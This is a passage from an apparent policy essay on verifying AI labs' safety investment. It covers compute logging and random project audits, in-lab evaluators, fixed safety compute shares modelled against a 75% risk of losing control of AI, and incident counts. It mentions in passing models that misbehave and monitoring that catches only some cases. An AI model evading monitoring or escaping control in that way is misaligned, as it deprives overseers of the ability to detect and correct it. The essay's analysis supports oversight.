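| EU code of practice | Voluntary; since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law behind it | A safety framework, reports on the riskiest models and serious incidents, all to the EU's AI Office | Management must oversee whether staff, money and compute are adequate, but need not publish figures |

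The European code comes closest. Labs that sign it promise that their management bodies will oversee the resources for managing severe risks, explicitly including money and computing power. The amounts must be appropriate to the risks, but the code sets no minimum, and a lab and a regulator could easily disagree about what is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

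SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing severe risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Outsiders learned from staff that OpenAI's superalignment team had been short of chips, so employees' reports may reveal more about hidden cuts than the published frameworks do. But an employee whose only complaint is that a team can't get enough chips might struggle to show a specific danger.

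SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine that size would hardly discourage a lab from giving a misleading figure, though bad publicity might.

### Logging and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish compute reports regularly, perhaps every two weeks. A lab would first log every job that uses its chips, recording who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. The logs would also include the code and data for research jobs, and the conversations for customers' requests unless the lab had agreed not to keep them.

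AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The lab would publish the totals, its methods and an estimate of its errors. It would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected projects outside capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. An outside auditor would check the report.

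The random sample makes large misclassifications hard to hide. If a tenth of the compute labeled as something else really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. A reader would also have to recognize from the project's description that it was capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the figures in the framework that labs already publish under SB 53, then moving them as soon as possible to a place where misreporting brings real liability, such as a company's financial reports. Shareholders can sue over misleading financial reports, and directors and chief executives who could be liable for the figures would, Dean and Larsen expect, check them more carefully. Even then, executives might lie, or staff might deceive them. The study of mines also supports using financial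 reports, because investors reacted more strongly when the information appeared there.

Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown, and it would be worse at protecting alignment research. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%. They admit that the basic version of the system wouldn't be reliable enough if labs had strong reasons to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of the lab's compute, an auditor could confirm the drop in capabilities work but might miss a cut that halved safety research, because research with little effect on capabilities takes only 4% of the compute in their example.

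The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the amount of compute, and its split between training and running models, as things outsiders can verify now or soon. Checking whether a computing job is for safety or capabilities research is hardest, because the same work can serve both.

Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities research if it had any positive effect on capabilities. That makes it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety, but a lab that wanted a high safety share might then neglect projects that advance both, including some of the most useful safety work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) address a similar problem with laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of compute. They want accounting rules that are hard to exploit but don't discourage labs from reducing risks.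 For example, a lab might run fewer safety experiments if they counted toward a legal threshold it wanted to stay below.

Dean and Larsen warn that labs can distort the figures without anyone setting out to deceive. People who know that the share matters may choose projects that raise it and give their own work the benefit of the doubt.

### Evaluators inside labs

An expert working inside a lab could learn what a compute log doesn't record, such as whether an alignment project is any good and why managers stopped it. Anthropic already plans to admit evaluators from several organizations. In November 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should put evaluators inside leading labs and require risk assessments and outside testing.

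In the terms of Edmans and colleagues' model, evaluators could turn some soft information into information that investors and regulators can use, without publishing trade secrets. An evaluator could report that safety's share of compute didn't fall in the weeks before insiders sold shares, or that managers cancelled three long-range projects for reasons that seemed sound. Outsiders would learn more about short-termism from either statement than from an annual budget.

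This works only if the evaluators are free to give bad news. At Boeing, some of the employees who checked its planes on the regulator's behalf knew of problems and kept quiet. An evaluator who depends on a lab for access, income or a future job may also be reluctant to criticize it. A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, which is one reason to require access by law. But a law can't guarantee good evaluators, and the people who best understand alignment research often work for the labs or would like to.

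Regular visits would give less protection than a permanent presence, because managers could schedule cuts between visits. Evaluators would also need to see proposals that managers had rejected. If they looked only at funded projects, they could judge all the research excellent without noticing that there was too little of it.

### Promising a fixed share

A lab could also promise a minimum share of compute for safety, which would leave managers less freedom to cut it before a funding round or a quarterly report. OpenAI's 20% pledge was an early attempt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out options that begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. According to Gan, the group also proposes minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research that outsiders can examine.

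One objection is that nobody yet knows how well safety research works, so a fixed share might turn out to be far too high or too low. Gan tested this in a version of the racing model with only one lab, which needs 18 months to reach the most advanced AI. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario, not from measurements.

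A regulator wants to reduce the danger but can cut the services customers receive by only a limited amount. It must choose fixed shares for the whole period before it knows which of 13 versions of the technology is true. In some versions, safety research is less productive, or its findings transfer less well to stronger models. For each version, Gan compared the risk under the regulator's choice with the risk under the best fixed shares for that version.

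Under the main limit on lost services, committing early raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten versions where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities. Customers lose the same amount in all ten, so the regulator can work out in advance which shares stay within the limit. The best shares are then nearly the same in each version.

Uncertainty added much more risk when safety research might also make AI more capable. The increase was as high as 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute that capabilities research released at the end, and 4.9 points if they could use none. Safety work that improves capabilities delays the lab less and harms customers less, so a regulator who knew about this benefit could have required more safety work. Besides being hard for auditors to classify, research that serves both purposes therefore makes it harder to choose the right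 share.

Gan's result that committing early sacrifices little applies only to comparisons between fixed shares. A planned change in the share over time can reduce risk more for the same loss to customers. Raising safety to 14.8% of compute throughout, at customers' expense, reduces the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Starting at 25.8% and returning to 5% after 30% of the progress in capabilities reduces it to 52.1%, with the same loss to customers. Early research protects against all the danger that comes later, and customers lose less early on because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

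A lab that follows this advice should promise a schedule that puts most of the effort at the start. OpenAI's pledge set no such schedule and covered only compute the company had already secured. In Gan's model, the share applies to a growing stock of chips. With compute doubling every six months, the number of chips in a constant 5% share doubles too.

The promise should also specify whether the extra safety compute comes from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's main case, customers are the better source if they could make good use of the extra chips once the race to improve AI ends. But capabilities research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than paying customers. Some of that served free users and Anthropic's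 own staff, so the research share might still have been below 64%. If it wasn't, capabilities research would be the better source under Gan's model.

Promising a fixed share of resources to safety would prevent hidden cuts to the total, which is one part of Stein's problem, if outsiders could check the share. Managers could still keep the promise while funding weak projects, or move the best researchers to products and leave the chips with the safety teams.

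### Money, audits or accidents

Regulators and investors could measure what a lab puts into safety, how it does the work, or what happens as a result. Each kind of measure can mislead in a different way.

| What outsiders measure | How it can mislead | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on safety | The lab can relabel ordinary costs, and higher salaries look like more research | Audited accounts with a fixed definition of safety |
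| Safety's share of compute | Large experiments count for more than careful thought, and some work serves two purposes | Logs of every job and random checks of projects |
| Whether the lab follows its safety procedures | Staff can complete every step without finding the real problems | Independent auditors who choose what to inspect |
| Incidents | A lab that looks less carefully finds fewer of them, and the worst may never have happened before | Outside testing and protection for staff who report problems |

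Compute is probably the easiest measure of safety work to check, because chips are expensive and leave records, but it is a poor guide to the quality of that work. Money has the same weakness and depends even more on how accountants divide costs.

Incidents matter most to the public, but counting them can discourage labs from looking for them. Suppose a lab's models misbehave 100 times a month and its monitoring catches 90 cases. If the lab halves its monitoring, it may catch only 45. Its published count would fall by half, although its models are no safer and it now misses 55 cases a month instead of 10. Rose's study of airlines had a similar difficulty, since an airline that takes safety seriously may report more hazards. An incident count is more useful if outsiders also know how much monitoring the lab did.

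A lab would find it harder to mislead outsiders who used several measures together. For example, it could raise its safety share by running large, pointless experiments, but an evaluator who read the results would notice. If it reported fewer incidents because it had looked less hard for them, outsiders would see the drop in monitoring in a log of its monitoring compute.

Research on dangers that no current model poses has no incidents to count and may have no standard procedure. Outsiders would have to rely on the amount of research and on experts' opinions of it. Dean and Larsen propose checking a random sample of projects to catch mislabeled work. The same sample could also help outsiders assess this research if independent researchers read the full projects and judged whether they were worth doing.
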